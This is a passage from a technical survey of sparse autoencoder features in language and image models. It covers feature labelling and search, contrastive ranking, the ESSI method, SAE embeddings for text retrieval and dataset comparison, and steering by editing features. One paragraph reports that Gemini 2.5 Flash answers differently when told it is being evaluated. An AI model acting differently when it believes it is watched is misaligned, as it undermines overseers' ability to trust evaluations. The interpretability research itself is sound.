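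The two kinds of label often complement each other. For example, one feature is active mainly on text about business and competition, and pushes the model's output towards war. This suggests that it promotes the word "war" in phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared labels from activating text with VocabProj labels for 100 features, using only labels that had passed both tests. The two labels were similar for 41% of the features. For 23%, the VocabProj label was a more general version of the other, and for another 23%, the two described different aspects that made sense together. The labels for the remaining 13% had no clear relation.

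Output tokens can also help activate features that seem dead. In one experiment, prompts built from the tokens a feature promotes or suppresses activated 62% of the residual-stream features that Neuronpedia listed as never active, but only 9.1% of those on MLP outputs. Most of the successful prompts were just the beginning-of-text marker followed by one token. A feature that responds to such an artificial prompt is not strictly dead, but it might still never be active in ordinary text.

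Output labels work poorly in early layers because the vectors there still have to pass through most of the model. They also cannot easily describe a feature for something that no word expresses, such as a token's position in the text.

### Searching the labels

The easiest way to find a feature for a concept is to search the labels. Neuronpedia matches queries to labels by meaning, so a search for "dogs" can also find labels about puppies. *ConceptViz* (2025) describes a tool that does this by converting the query and every label into vectors of 3,072 numbers and ranking the labels by cosine similarity to the query. The tool also recommends a dictionary based on how many of the closest 10, 100 and 1,000 labels come from each one.

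Searching labels takes little effort once the labels exist, but it cannot find a feature whose label is missing or wrong, and it may return a feature whose label fits the query better than the feature does. For example, Neuronpedia has two labels for feature 9246 in one GPT-2 dictionary. The label from GPT-3.5 Turbo describes phrases about searching or looking for something, while the label from GPT-4o mini describes the word "search" and its variations. Someone interested in the act of searching can check which label is more accurate by testing the feature on a sentence such as "She looked everywhere for her keys," which describes searching without using the word "search".

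Many features can also share a label. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 features from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-70M that researchers had labelled by hand. These features had only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of them shared a label with at least one other feature. The most common label, "plural nouns", was used for 101 features.

McCann measures how much uncertainty remains about a feature's identity once its label is known:

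remaining uncertainty = Σ (nₐ / N) log₂ nₐ

Here N is the number of features, nₐ is the number with label *a*, and the sum runs over all labels. A label that only one feature has adds nothing to the sum. For these 722 features the total is 2.85 bits, about the same as choosing between seven equally likely features. The label "plural nouns" accounts for almost a third of the total.

These features come from two models and many layers, so a search within one dictionary would return fewer duplicates. But the 101 "plural nouns" features come from only 18 places in the models, an average of more than five per place. McCann expects automatic labels to overlap at least as much, but has not tested this.

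Detection scores do not reveal the problem, because the passages that do not activate the feature are usually random. The label "plural nouns" can separate a feature's passages from random text without separating them from a similar feature's passages. McCann proposes testing each label on pairs of passages, one that activates only the feature and one that activates only a close neighbour. A label that fits both equally well would score about 0.5. This test would need roughly 32 times as many judgements as ordinary detection.

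Users can also search for features without using labels. With Neuronpedia's "Search via Inference", they enter a text and get the features most active on it, which they can sort by a single token. Sometimes one text is enough to find the feature. For example, *Qwen-Scope* ranked features by their activation when a model unexpectedly switched from English to Chinese, and found a Chinese-language feature. But a sentence about *Great Expectations*, the example in Neuronpedia's documentation, also contains names, grammar and punctuation, so users can't tell from that sentence alone which features are active because of the concept.

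### Comparing examples with and without the concept

Researchers find the feature for a concept by collecting examples that have the concept and examples that do not, running both sets through the model and the SAE, and ranking the features by how much their activations differ between the two sets. *Qwen-Scope* calls these contrastive methods. They need no feature labels, so they can find a feature that nobody has described. Collecting good examples takes the most work, and after that the model only has to process each example once.

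Most examples are texts with many tokens, so researchers first have to reduce each feature's activations to one value per text. *MAxBench* (2026) uses the activation on the last token, which misses features that are active only earlier. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) averages over the model's response, which can dilute a feature that is active on a single word. Taking the maximum avoids both problems, but one stray activation can then make a whole text look like a match. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) uses the maximum for its SAE baseline, but it picks the feature by its label, which relies on the label being correct.

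There are also several ways to rank the features. For each feature, *MAxBench* tries nine activation thresholds and keeps the one with the highest Matthews correlation coefficient, which is the correlation between whether the feature is above the threshold and whether the example has the concept. Another option is the AUROC, the probability that a random example with the concept activates the feature more than a random example without it. An AUROC of 0.5 means that the feature is useless for telling them apart, and 1 means that it separates them perfectly.

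Contrastive ranking finds whatever differs between the two sets of examples, which may not be the concept. If all the examples about dogs come from forums and all the others from newspapers, features for informal writing will rank highly. *Steering grids* reduces this risk by comparing the set of interest, A, with two other sets, B and C:

score = ½ [z(A − B) + z(A − C)]

A, B and C are the feature's mean activations on each set, and z expresses each difference in standard deviations from the average across all features. A feature that is 6 standard deviations above average in the comparison with B but average in the comparison with C scores 3. A feature that is 4 standard deviations above average in both comparisons scores 4, so it ranks higher. The ranking was also repeated on 500 random resamples of the examples to check that the same features stayed near the top.

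Researchers have begun to automate this work with AI agents. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026), one agent finds features that mark a given category of text, and another labels them and refines the labels over several rounds. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) tests how well agents find the feature for a given concept. It gives equal weight to how highly the feature ranks on texts with the concept, how well the feature distinguishes those texts from similar ones without the concept, and whether changing the feature moves the model's output towards the concept.

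### Why one feature is often not enough

The best single feature for a concept often covers only part of it. The apostrophe features described earlier are one example, and McCann's "plural nouns" features are another. The researchers who labelled the plural noun features noted that some are active mainly in scientific text, in algebra, or on nouns in certain grammatical positions. A specific feature can also take over some cases that a general one should cover, which researchers call absorption.

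Suppose three features are active on 50%, 30% and 15% of plural nouns, with no overlap, so that together they cover 95%. A ranking by coverage would put the first feature on top, but that feature misses half of the plural nouns, and removing it from the model would leave the concept in place for that half.

Taking the top 10 features from a ranking may not solve this. Several of them may be active on the same examples and so add little to each other, and each extra feature brings its own false activations. *MAxBench* uses the top features as alternative directions for the same concept, which works only if they all correspond to it. A sparse classifier predicts whether the concept is present from a small number of features, which shows how well those features predict it together. Choosing the set is difficult because there are too many combinations to try them all.

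### ESSI, a search for a small set of features

Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, describes an efficient way to choose such a set and tests it on an image model, SDXL-Turbo. Each activation vector in an image model corresponds to a patch of the image, much as each one in a language model corresponds to a token. Baker generated 25 images for each of 20 kinds of object, such as horses, sandwiches and waterfalls, and encoded the patches with a public SAE with 5,120 features. A separate model, SAM 3, outlined the object in each image so that patches containing the concept could be separated from the background. A version for text would need labels showing which tokens express the concept, but most datasets have labels only for whole texts.

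ESSI first ranks the features by how large a share of the total activation they have on the object, compared with their share on the other 19 kinds of object:

score(i) = μᵢ(object) / Σⱼ μⱼ(object) − μᵢ(others) / Σⱼ μⱼ(others)

Here μᵢ is the mean activation of feature *i* inside the outlines. The table shows a made-up example for horses with three features.

| Feature | Mean on horses | Share | Mean on other objects | Share | Score |
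|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.60 | 18 | 0.90 | −0.30 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Feature 1 is the most active on horses, but ESSI discards it because it is even more dominant on other objects. ESSI ranks Feature 2 first. Feature 3 is equally active on horses and other objects, and its score is positive only because total activation is lower on horses, so a positive score alone is weak evidence that a feature is specific to horses.

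To decide how many features to keep, ESSI then trains a classifier on all 5,120 features to tell patches inside the outline from patches outside it. It looks for the smallest number of top-ranked features, up to 64, that lets a classifier reach 95% of the full classifier's accuracy on new images. If the full classifier is right 96% of the time, for example, the target is 91.2%. ESSI uses binary search, which takes about six classifiers instead of 64 but can miss the smallest set if adding features sometimes lowers the accuracy.

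The target can be too easy to reach. If an object fills 8% of the patches, a classifier that always answers "no" is right 92% of the time and would pass in the example above. The classifier also only has to distinguish a horse from its background, so a feature for animals in general might be enough.

### Removing and inserting objects

Baker tested the chosen features by using them to remove each object from images and to insert it into others. For removal, ESSI reduces the features' activations or makes them negative. It uses the weakest edit that hides the object from another classifier in at least 95% of the patches where that classifier detected it before the edit. This classifier is trained on the model's raw activations and can still detect the object through features outside the set.

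Baker then generated 1,000 images, one for each of the 20 objects in each of 50 styles, and repeated this with each object removed in turn. The removal score averages two shares: the share of target-object images in which an image classifier no longer recognises the target, and the share of other images in which it still recognises the right object. Doing nothing would score about 0.5. For insertion, ESSI adds the features' decoder directions to the part of an image that shows a different object. The insertion score is the change in the classifier's score for the new object divided by the average change in its scores for the other 19.

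Baker compared ESSI with four other methods. Adaptive thresholding repeatedly trains a classifier and drops the least useful features, and optimal sparse probing (OSP) uses mathematical optimisation to search for the best small set of features. SAeUron ranks features much as ESSI does, but without outlines, and generates images to find the best number of features and the best strength. CASL trains a new edit for each concept by running the image model many times. The table gives removal scores for the automatic strength and for a strength found by generating and checking images. Insertion scores use the strength found by checking images. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations needed to choose the features for one concept.

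| Method | Removal, automatic strength | Removal, searched strength | Insertion, searched strength | Compute (trillions of operations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESSI | 0.833 | 0.911 | 2.64 | 27.8 |
| Adaptive thresholding | 0.830 | 0.845 | 2.52 | 27.8 |
| OSP | 0.830 | 0.804 | 1.88 | 27.9 |
| SAeUron | 0.850 | 0.960 | 2.48 | 250,000 |
| CASL | 0.503 | 0.502 | 0.51 | 56,300 |

ESSI chooses its features with about 9,000 times less compute than SAeUron and 2,000 times less than CASL. Adaptive thresholding and OSP need equally little compute, because they also work from stored activations and generate no images during the search. SAeUron is the best at removal. ESSI's best results, 0.911 for removal and 2.64 for insertion, depend on searching for the right strength, which takes another 30,600 trillion operations. With this included, ESSI uses only about eight times less compute than SAeUron.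 CASL's poor results may be weak evidence about the method, since its inventors developed it for a different image model and tested it on faces.

The insertion scores count both increases and decreases in the classifier's score for the new object, so they measure how specific an edit is but do not show that the object appeared in the image.

The averages also hide large differences between objects. With the automatic strength, ESSI removed frogs, butterflies and waterfalls almost perfectly, but its removal scores for the sea, birds and humans were between 0.50 and 0.51, about what doing nothing would achieve. Searching for a better strength raised the score for birds to 0.995 but left humans at 0.51. SAeUron scored 0.87 or more on humans with either strength, using the same dictionary at the same layer. The dictionary therefore contained features that could remove humans from images, but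 ESSI probably failed to find them.

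## Can features be used to search and analyse text?

Feature dictionaries can also help people study text. Running a document through a language model and its SAE shows which features are active on it. Once labelled, these features work like thousands of tags that nobody had to choose in advance. A researcher could use them to find chatbot replies that repeat themselves or to learn how two datasets differ.

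There are two main ways to search and analyse text with features. One runs the documents through a general language model and uses the features of an SAE trained on that model. The other trains an SAE on a retriever, a model built for search, and uses the features to run, explain or change the retriever's searches.

### Turning a document into a list of features

In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran each document through Llama 3.3 70B and used an SAE with 65,536 features. Goodfire had trained the SAE on the model's activations from chatbot conversations. Goodfire's labels cover 61,521 of the features, perhaps because the company removed many that it considered harmful.

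For each feature, the method keeps only the strongest activation in the document. If a feature's activations on five tokens are 0, 0, 3, 1 and 0, the document's value for that feature is 3. Each document becomes a list of 65,536 numbers, mostly zeros, which Jiang and colleagues call an SAE embedding.

The usual alternative to an SAE embedding is a dense embedding, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers that a model computes for the whole text. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, but the individual numbers have no known meaning, so users cannot pick out the ones that concern tone. With an SAE embedding, they can select features by their labels.

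Researchers can process text with a different model from the one that generated it, so a single dictionary for an open model can help them study the replies of closed models such as GPT-5.

### Searching for a property

Most search tools look for texts about a topic. Jiang and colleagues tested searches for properties that a text has but may not mention, such as hedging or a particular style of reasoning. Their method has three steps:

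1. Compare the query with every label, using dense embeddings of both, and pick the features with the closest labels.
2. Optionally, have a language model drop irrelevant features and rank the rest.
3. Score each document by a weighted sum of its values for the chosen features.

A setting called the temperature controls how the weight is divided among features. At a very low temperature, almost all of it goes to the top feature, while higher temperatures spread it over several.

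In the made-up example below, someone is looking for texts whose writer is unsure. The three chosen features have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

| Document | "Mentions of uncertainty" | "Admissions that the speaker may be wrong" | "Softening words" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I may be wrong, but perhaps it will rain" | 4 | 5 | 6 | 4.7 |
| "The outcome of the trial is uncertain" | 6 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 |
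| "Add two eggs, then stir gently" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |

If all the weight were on the first feature, the sentence about the trial would rank first, even though its writer expresses no doubt about the statement. Jiang and colleagues found that very low temperatures worked poorly on all their datasets. They attribute this to labels that are too specific or inaccurate, so a single feature is not enough.

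The benchmark has six datasets of 10,000 texts each, with 30 to 50 queries per dataset. One query is for texts in which the model admits that it lacks information. A language model judged which texts matched each query.

The benchmark's main measure is mean average precision (MAP), the mean of average precision over all queries. For each relevant text, precision is the share of texts ranked at or above it that are relevant. A query's average precision is the mean of these values. If the only two relevant texts rank first and fourth, the average precision is (1/1 + 2/4) / 2 = 0.75.

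Jiang and colleagues compared the features with dense embeddings from OpenAI, Google and Qwen. They also had a language model write phrases that a matching text might contain, then searched for those phrases with dense embeddings or keywords. The strongest alternative to the features was searching for such phrases with OpenAI's embeddings. The table compares this method with the features and with a ranking that merges the two.

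| Dataset | OpenAI embeddings with phrases | Features | Merged ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot prompts | 0.412 | 0.361 | 0.470 |
| Chatbot replies | 0.373 | 0.418 | 0.476 |
| Reasoning traces | 0.333 | 0.409 | 0.396 |
| The Pile | 0.446 | 0.443 | 0.530 |
| Biology abstracts | 0.524 | 0.529 | 0.585 |
| Short stories | 0.406 | 0.468 | 0.496 |

Across the six datasets, the features average 0.438 and the OpenAI embeddings 0.416. The features are clearly better on three datasets, clearly worse on one and about equal on two. The merged ranking averages 0.492, which suggests that the two methods find different texts. It scores highest on every dataset except reasoning traces, where the features alone do better. Jiang and colleagues chose the temperature and the number of phrases by average performance on these same datasets, so both methods' scores may be slightly inflated.

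The query for replies stuck in a repetitive loop shows how the methods differ. OpenAI's embeddings returned a text about a model's memory becoming corrupted, which discusses this kind of failure but is not an example of it. Adding phrases written by the language model, such as "The sky is blue. The sky is blue", did not help much, and the top result was "Grass is green." The features returned a French text that kept repeating "de la peur" and a recipe that listed the same ingredients twice. The features had labels such as "Model is stuck in a repetitive output loop", so the search did not depend on particular words. For this query, the average precision was 0.532 with features and 0.129 with OpenAI's embeddings and phrases.

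Features also did much better at finding prompts that mix languages (0.810 against 0.235) or contain emojis (0.480 against 0.066). They did much worse at finding requests for a fictional story (0.110 against 0.719). The top feature for that query was labelled as requests for creative writing in general, so it probably also picked up poems and other texts. Better labels can help, as Jiang and colleagues got better results on some datasets after relabelling the features with similar text.

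They also repeated some of their tests with Gemma Scope's dictionaries and Neuronpedia's labels. Search improved with wider dictionaries and larger models, but width mattered more. Dictionaries with 16,000 features performed about equally well for Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Users of Gemma Scope might therefore do better to try a wider dictionary before a larger model.

### Comparing datasets

To compare two datasets, Jiang and colleagues calculate the share of documents in each that activate a feature, and subtract one share from the other. With more than two datasets, they subtract the highest share among the others from the share in the dataset of interest. They then relabel up to 200 features with the largest differences and have a language model turn them into at most ten hypotheses. Finally, a judge model checks every document for each hypothesised property, because a feature's activity may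 differ between datasets even when the property its label describes does not.

They used this method to compare chatbots' replies to 1,000 prompts. Grok-4 asked for more context more often than nine other models, 45.6 percentage points ahead of GPT-5, which came second. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, used tables 38.1 points more often than the next model. Gemini 2.5 Pro opened with an enthusiastic phrase such as "Of course!" 50.9 points more often than the next model.

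For comparison, a language model described the differences between replies to each prompt and then summarised or clustered its descriptions. The hypotheses from features had larger verified differences on average, but some of the main findings were nearly the same. The clustering method also found that Grok-4 invites further interaction (a difference of 46.1 points) and that GPT-OSS-120B relies heavily on tables (34.6 points).

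Language models also did well in a test where the differences between datasets were already known, and a judge scored how closely each method's answer matched the truth. The features scored 0.75 on film genres and 0.80 on tones of writing. GPT-5, given both datasets and asked for the main difference, scored 0.90 and 0.78. Features are therefore more useful when there are many datasets to compare. Another reason to use features is the number of tokens needed to produce hypotheses, which the table shows for each method.

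| Comparison | Features | Language model with summaries | Language model with clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of three models against nine others | 3.5 million | 25.3 million | 27.5 million |
| LLaVA-Next against Vicuna-7B | 0.7 million | 1.7 million | 1.3 million |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with and without a system prompt | 7.4 million | 15.4 million | 13.3 million |

Using features took roughly two to eight times fewer tokens than the other methods. The savings are largest when many models are compared, because the reader model processes each reply only once, while the other methods process the replies again for every comparison. The totals combine tokens from models of different sizes and prices, so the savings in money could be larger or smaller.

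The comparison with system prompts tested whether Gemini 2.5 Flash behaves differently when told it is being evaluated. On coding problems, this prompt made the model state the problem's objective 23.4 percentage points more often than without a system prompt. Telling the model that it was deployed in production made it break problems into explicit steps 18.2 points more often. Both prompts led to more structured answers, so the change may have little to do with evaluation itself.

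Similar comparisons can track changes over time. Jiang and colleagues looked for features that became more common with each of five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5. Each new model discussed trade-offs or criticisms in more of its answers, and from GPT-4.1 onwards the models offered personalised follow-ups.

### Finding unexpected links in training data

Features can also reveal properties that tend to occur together. Some links are obvious, such as dogs and pets, but others can expose a bias or an error in how someone built the dataset. Jiang and colleagues measure the link between two features with normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI):

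NPMI(i, j) = ln[p(i, j) / (p(i) p(j))] / −ln p(i, j)

Here p(i) is the share of documents in which feature *i* is active, and p(i, j) is the share in which both features are active. NPMI is 0 if the features are independent and 1 if they always occur together. For example, two features that are each active in 1% of documents would both be active in about 0.01% of documents if they were independent. If they are always active in the same documents, the formula gives ln(100) / ln(100) = 1. The method keeps only pairs that have a high NPMI and whose labels differ in meaning, so that obvious pairs are removed.

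One test used 990 texts from the Pile and 10 added texts with artificial links, such as Croatian text full of emojis. The features recovered the links, while a language model that received the texts directly found them only in some orderings of the dataset. The results depended heavily on the dictionary. Using the 16,000-feature Gemma Scope dictionary recovered none of the links, and none of its labels contained the words "Croatian" or "Slavic".

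The most useful example comes from the training data of Tulu-3, an open chat model based on Llama-3.1-8B. In 10,000 pairs of prompts and responses, features for mathematics, lists and mathematical formatting in the prompts were linked to features for "hope" in the responses. Jiang and colleagues read the examples and found that many answers to mathematics problems contained the phrase "I hope it is correct", which came from a formatting instruction given to the model that generated the data.

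They then tested whether Tulu-3 had picked up this habit by writing new prompts that varied in five properties suggested by the data, including whether the problem had several parts and whether it involved a character. Tulu-3 used the phrase, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's chat version of the base model, never did. Problems with several parts and a character triggered it most, including some coding problems. The model had therefore learned to connect the phrase with features of the prompt that had nothing to do with whether the answer was correct.

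This audit is small but complete: it starts with an odd pattern in the data, uses it to make a prediction about the model, and tests that prediction. The language model that Jiang and colleagues used for comparison did not find the link. They did not report a comparison with a simple count of repeated phrases, which might also have found a fixed sentence like this one. With this method, people also have to read examples and decide which of the many linked pairs are worth following up.

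### Grouping texts by style

Dense embeddings usually group texts by topic. When Jiang and colleagues used them to group 1,000 solutions to school mathematics problems, the groups were about money, time and counting objects. When they instead used only the 500 features with labels closest to "step by step reasoning", the groups reflected how the solutions were written. Some used words like "first" and "then", some used "so" and "since", and others went straight to the calculation.

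The groups were not always clear-cut. Given only the descriptions of the groups, a language model assigned 55% to 75% of the solutions to the right group. With dense embeddings, the range was 42% to 98%. Neither method could sort a set of Twitter posts by their known emotions. Jiang and colleagues point out that SAEs are not trained to measure similarity. If a dictionary has many features for sadness and few for surprise, the method may separate different kinds of sadness before it separates sadness from surprise.

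### Training an SAE on a search model

A dense retriever turns queries and documents into vectors and returns the documents whose vectors are most similar to the query's, usually by cosine similarity. This helps it match texts that use different words for the same thing, but the similarity score does not show why a document ranked highly. Researchers can train an SAE on these vectors much as they would on a language model's activations. In many of the resulting dictionaries, a feature describes a whole text rather than one token.

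In an early example, *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), O'Neill, Wu and colleagues trained separate SAEs on OpenAI's embeddings of 272,000 astrophysics abstracts and 153,000 computer science abstracts. Language models labelled the features and scored the labels, much as described earlier. The median correlation between the scorer's confidence and the features' actual activity was 0.85 to 0.98 for astrophysics, depending on the SAE, but only 0.65 to 0.71 for computer science. They also let users change a query's features to adjust its meaning.

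In *Decoding Dense Embeddings*, Park, Kim and Ko (2025) measured how well search works when a retriever's original vectors are replaced with SAE reconstructions. They trained the SAEs on a retriever called SimLM, using about 8.8 million passages and 500,000 queries from MS MARCO, a standard search dataset. The table gives the mean reciprocal rank (MRR@10), which is 1 divided by the rank of the correct passage, or 0 if it is not in the top ten, averaged over all queries. The last column shows how often GPT-4.1 mini could identify the one passage that did not activate a feature when it was mixed with nine that did.

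| Active features per text | MRR@10 | Share of original | Odd passage spotted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No SAE | 0.411 | 100% | – |
| 32 | 0.328 | 80% | 86% |
| 48 | 0.338 | 82% | 83% |
| 64 | 0.347 | 84% | 81% |
| 128 | 0.371 | 90% | 76% |

More active features preserve the search results better but are harder to interpret. Reconstruction mainly disrupts the order of the best results. Even with 32 active features, the correct passage is in the top 1,000 for 96.4% of queries, compared with 98.6% for the original vectors. Reconstructed vectors could therefore work well for a first search whose results another model then sorts.

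Park and colleagues also tested whether the labels help people understand the vectors. Annotators saw the labels and strengths of a passage's active features and tried to pick the passage out of ten. They succeeded for 94.3% of 600 passages, but the other nine were random, so a rough idea of the topic would often have been enough. In a harder task, annotators predicted which of two documents the retriever would rank higher for a query, and were right 90% to 94% of the time.

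### Using features as search terms

Keyword search engines use an inverted index, which lists the documents that contain each word. Searches are fast because they only look at documents that share a word with the query, but a search for "womb" will miss a passage that uses only "uterus". Features are sparse like words, so they can go in the same kind of index, and a feature for pregnancy can match passages that use either word.

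The standard way to rank documents in keyword search is BM25. It adds up a score for each term that the query and the document share. Applied to features, the score of document D for query Q is:

score(Q, D) = Σⱼ wⱼ(Q) · IDF(j) · f(j, D)(k₁ + 1) / (f(j, D) + k₁K)

IDF(j) = ln[(N − n(j) + 0.5) / (n(j) + 0.5)]

K = 1 − b + b · (length of D / average length)

Here f(j, D) is the strength of feature *j* in the document, wⱼ(Q) is its strength in the query, N is the number of documents, and n(j) is the number of documents in which the feature is active. When searching by words, f(j, D) is the number of times the word occurs and wⱼ(Q) is usually left out. k₁ controls how quickly repetition stops raising the score, and b controls how much long documents are penalised.

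Suppose there are 1,000 documents, all of average length, and k₁ is 1.2. A feature for the pelvis is active in 10 documents, so its IDF is 4.55. A feature for health is active in 400, so its IDF is 0.41. A query activates both with a strength of 1. A document with a strength of 1 on each feature scores 4.55 + 0.41, or about 4.95. A document with a strength of 16 on health and none on the pelvis scores only 0.83. The health feature is too common to help much in identifying relevant documents. Because of k₁, raising its strength from 1 to 16 also only about doubles its contribution.

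Park and colleagues indexed SimLM's features with a variant of BM25. On MS MARCO, this gave an MRR@10 of 0.368, about twice keyword BM25's 0.183 but below the original SimLM retriever's 0.411. A smaller version, which stored at most 24 features per passage, scored 0.343 and needed a 0.57 GB index, slightly smaller than the keyword index. SPLADE v2, a neural model trained to choose and weight words for an index, scored 0.340 with a 2.6 GB index. SPLADE did better on one of two smaller test sets, where many queries named specific people, places or things.

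The features also helped with the 988 queries for which BM25 keyword search did not find the correct passage in its top 1,000 results. On these queries, the larger feature index scored 0.143, compared with 0.106 for SPLADE and 0.185 for SimLM itself. The features therefore kept much, but not all, of SimLM's ability to match queries to passages that use different words.

Park and colleagues trained their SAE on the passages they later searched. Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Terms*, instead trained SAEs on general web text and tested them on BEIR, a collection of 15 search datasets from different fields. They also applied the SAEs to the retrievers' vectors for each token, before the retrievers combine these into one vector per text. Each SAE has 32,768 features, of which 16 are active on each token, and took less than two hours to train on one graphics processor.

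They calculate a feature's strength in a document by adding up its activations over all tokens and taking the square root. Activations of 1, 3, 5 and 7 would give a strength of 4. This worked slightly better than taking the maximum, probably because repeated weak activations are also evidence. The table shows BEIR results in nDCG@10, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when the most relevant documents are near the top of the first ten results.

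| Model | Its usual scoring | BM25 over its features |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, not trained for search | – | 0.245 |
| Contriever | 0.415 | 0.474 |
| Nomic | 0.521 | 0.526 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | 0.547 | 0.500 |

Keyword BM25 scored 0.419 and SPLADE-v3 0.502. Features clearly improved Contriever, an older retriever. Nomic's result is best treated as a tie, since the difference is small and Clavié and colleagues tuned the BM25 settings for each dataset. Features made GTE-ModernColBERT worse. It already compares the token vectors of a query and a document directly, so it has less to gain from them. BERT's low score shows that the SAE doesn't create a good search vocabulary unless the model has already learned the relevant distinctions.

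The largest improvement was on LIMIT, a test designed to be easy for keyword search but very hard for retrievers that use one vector per document. Contriever found 2.7% of the relevant documents in its top 20 results, while BM25 over its SAE features found 51% and BM25 over keywords found 95%. The gain over Contriever may come partly from using token vectors rather than from the SAE, because separate features for each token can preserve details that are lost when Contriever averages all the token vectors into one.

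BM25 works on features partly because their frequencies resemble those of words. Under Zipf's law, the *r*-th most common word appears about 1/*r* times as often as the most common one. A few words are very common and most are rare, so IDF is informative. The SAE features roughly follow this pattern, although more of them are active in almost all documents. SPLADE's terms fit it less well, and BM25 scoring makes SPLADE's results worse.

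Clavié and colleagues had a language model sort the features into three types. About a third respond to a particular word, such as "bridge". Around 10% cover a narrow idea, such as buying, and most of the rest cover a broad topic, such as archaeology. This mix may explain why the features handle both exact matches and related words. However, Clavié and colleagues note that the features do not match the best systems that combine keyword search with dense retrieval.

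### Changing the features of a query

Because each feature has a decoder direction, users can change a search without changing its words. They could strengthen a feature for clinical trials, for example, to move medical studies up the results. Suppose a query has the vector **q** and a document has the vector **z**, scaled to length 1. Adding δ times a feature's direction **d** to the query changes the score that determines the ranking to:

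(**q** + δ**d**) · **z** = **q** · **z** + δ(**d** · **z**)

Each document's score rises in proportion to the dot product of its vector with the feature's direction, **d**. If two documents score 0.80 and 0.78, and their dot products with **d** are 0.1 and 0.4, adding the direction with δ = 0.1 raises the scores to 0.81 and 0.82, so they swap places. This can have side effects, because a document whose vector points along **d** will also gain even if the feature's label does not describe it.

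O'Neill and colleagues edit the query's features and then use the decoder to turn them back into a vector. Decoding introduces reconstruction error, which can change the results even when no feature is edited. Adding only the change to the original query, as in the formula, avoids this.

Cai, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Xetrieval*, tested how much features influence a retriever's scores. They cite Kang, Wang and Xiong (2025), who trained features for retrieval and used them to steer search results. Cai and colleagues were concerned that an SAE might miss meanings that a document only implies, such as its possible uses. They therefore trained three small networks to predict the vector a document would have if it were rewritten as a summary, a description of its purpose, or a set of questions and answers. The SAE learns from vectors of such rewrites as well as from the original documents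 and queries.

To explain a match, the system lists the features that are active on both the query and at least one version of the document. For a question about Marx's theory of profit, an ordinary SAE explained the match with features for economic theory and for detailed explanations. Xetrieval found features for wage labour, surplus value and the distribution of income.

Cai and colleagues then removed the directions of these shared features from the document's original vector, and its average similarity to the query fell on all seven datasets they tried. Keeping only those directions raised the similarity. Some effect like this is expected, because removing something two vectors share usually makes them less similar. But with the same number of features removed, Xetrieval's features had a larger average effect than the ordinary SAE's, so its explanations seem to identify more of what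 the score depends on.

In another experiment, they looked for features that matter for a whole search task. They scored each feature by how often it was active on both the query and the document in relevant pairs, minus how often it was in irrelevant pairs. They used 30% of the queries to choose features, then tested the effect of weakening or strengthening those features in the remaining queries and in the documents. Weakening the chosen features made search worse on most datasets. Strengthening them kept the results about the same or improved them, while strengthening an equal number of other features made search worse. The exception was a dataset of tweets, perhaps because the tweets are short and cover so many topics that few features matter for all of them.

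These changes are relative to search with reconstructed vectors, which may already be worse than the original retriever, so an improvement from strengthening features does not show that a search engine would benefit. Cai and colleagues did improve the original retriever in a separate test, but without using SAE features. They added the query's similarity to the three predicted versions of each document, which raised the average nDCG@10 from 61.5% to 64.2% for the model they studied most.

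## Can a model's output be steered by changing its features?

Steering means changing the values of a language model's features while it writes, which can change the text it produces. In the best-known example, from 2024, Templeton and colleagues clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet to a high value, and the model's answers turned to the bridge. One example is little evidence of how often steering works for other features, or whether it works better than asking the model to mention the bridge, and researchers have since argued about both questions.

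### Three ways to edit a feature

To edit a feature, researchers change the activation vector at the SAE's layer and let the rest of the model run as usual, normally at every token. The three common edits all add some multiple δ of the feature's decoder direction **d**ᵢ to the activation vector **x**:

**x**′ = **x** + δ**d**ᵢ

| Edit | δ | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | −fᵢ | Removes the feature's contribution |
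| Clamping at α | α − fᵢ | Fixes the feature's activation at α |
| Addition with strength *s* | *s* | Adds the same amount on every token |

Here fᵢ is the feature's activation before the edit. In the earlier example, the activation vector was (3.5, 3.2), and feature 3 had an activation of 4 and the direction (0.6, 0.8). Ablating feature 3 subtracts 4 × (0.6, 0.8), or (2.4, 3.2), and leaves (1.1, 0). Clamping it at 8 instead adds (2.4, 3.2) to the original vector and gives (5.9, 6.4).

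On this token, adding feature 3 with a strength of 4 would give the same result as clamping it at 8. On a token where feature 3 is inactive, however, clamping at 8 adds (4.8, 6.4), while addition still contributes (2.4, 3.2). If the feature already had an activation of 10, clamping at 8 would weaken it.

Papers often describe clamping as a longer procedure. Jørgensen and Hansen encode the vector, replace one feature's activation with α, decode the result and add back the original reconstruction error:

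**x**′ = **x̂**(edited features) + (**x** − **x̂**)

This gives the same vector as the shorter formula. Without the error term, the model would receive only the edited reconstruction, so ablation in the example would leave (1, 0) instead of (1.1, 0). The difference is small here, but in a real model the error can be large enough to change the text even without any edit. With the error added back, clamping a feature at its current value changes nothing, so any change in the text must come from the edit. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) avoids the problem by adding decoder directions directly to the model's activations.

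Even an edit that changes only one feature's activation can affect other features. Clamping feature 3 at 8 raises the vector's dot product with direction 2 from 3.2 to 6.4, although feature 2 is inactive. The SAE's encoder can learn to cancel this interference, but the model's later layers may not do the same.

### Choosing the strength

Features differ in scale, so researchers often set the steering strength as a multiple of the feature's highest known activation, called the steering factor. If a feature's highest known activation is 50, a steering factor of 2 adds 100 times its decoder direction.

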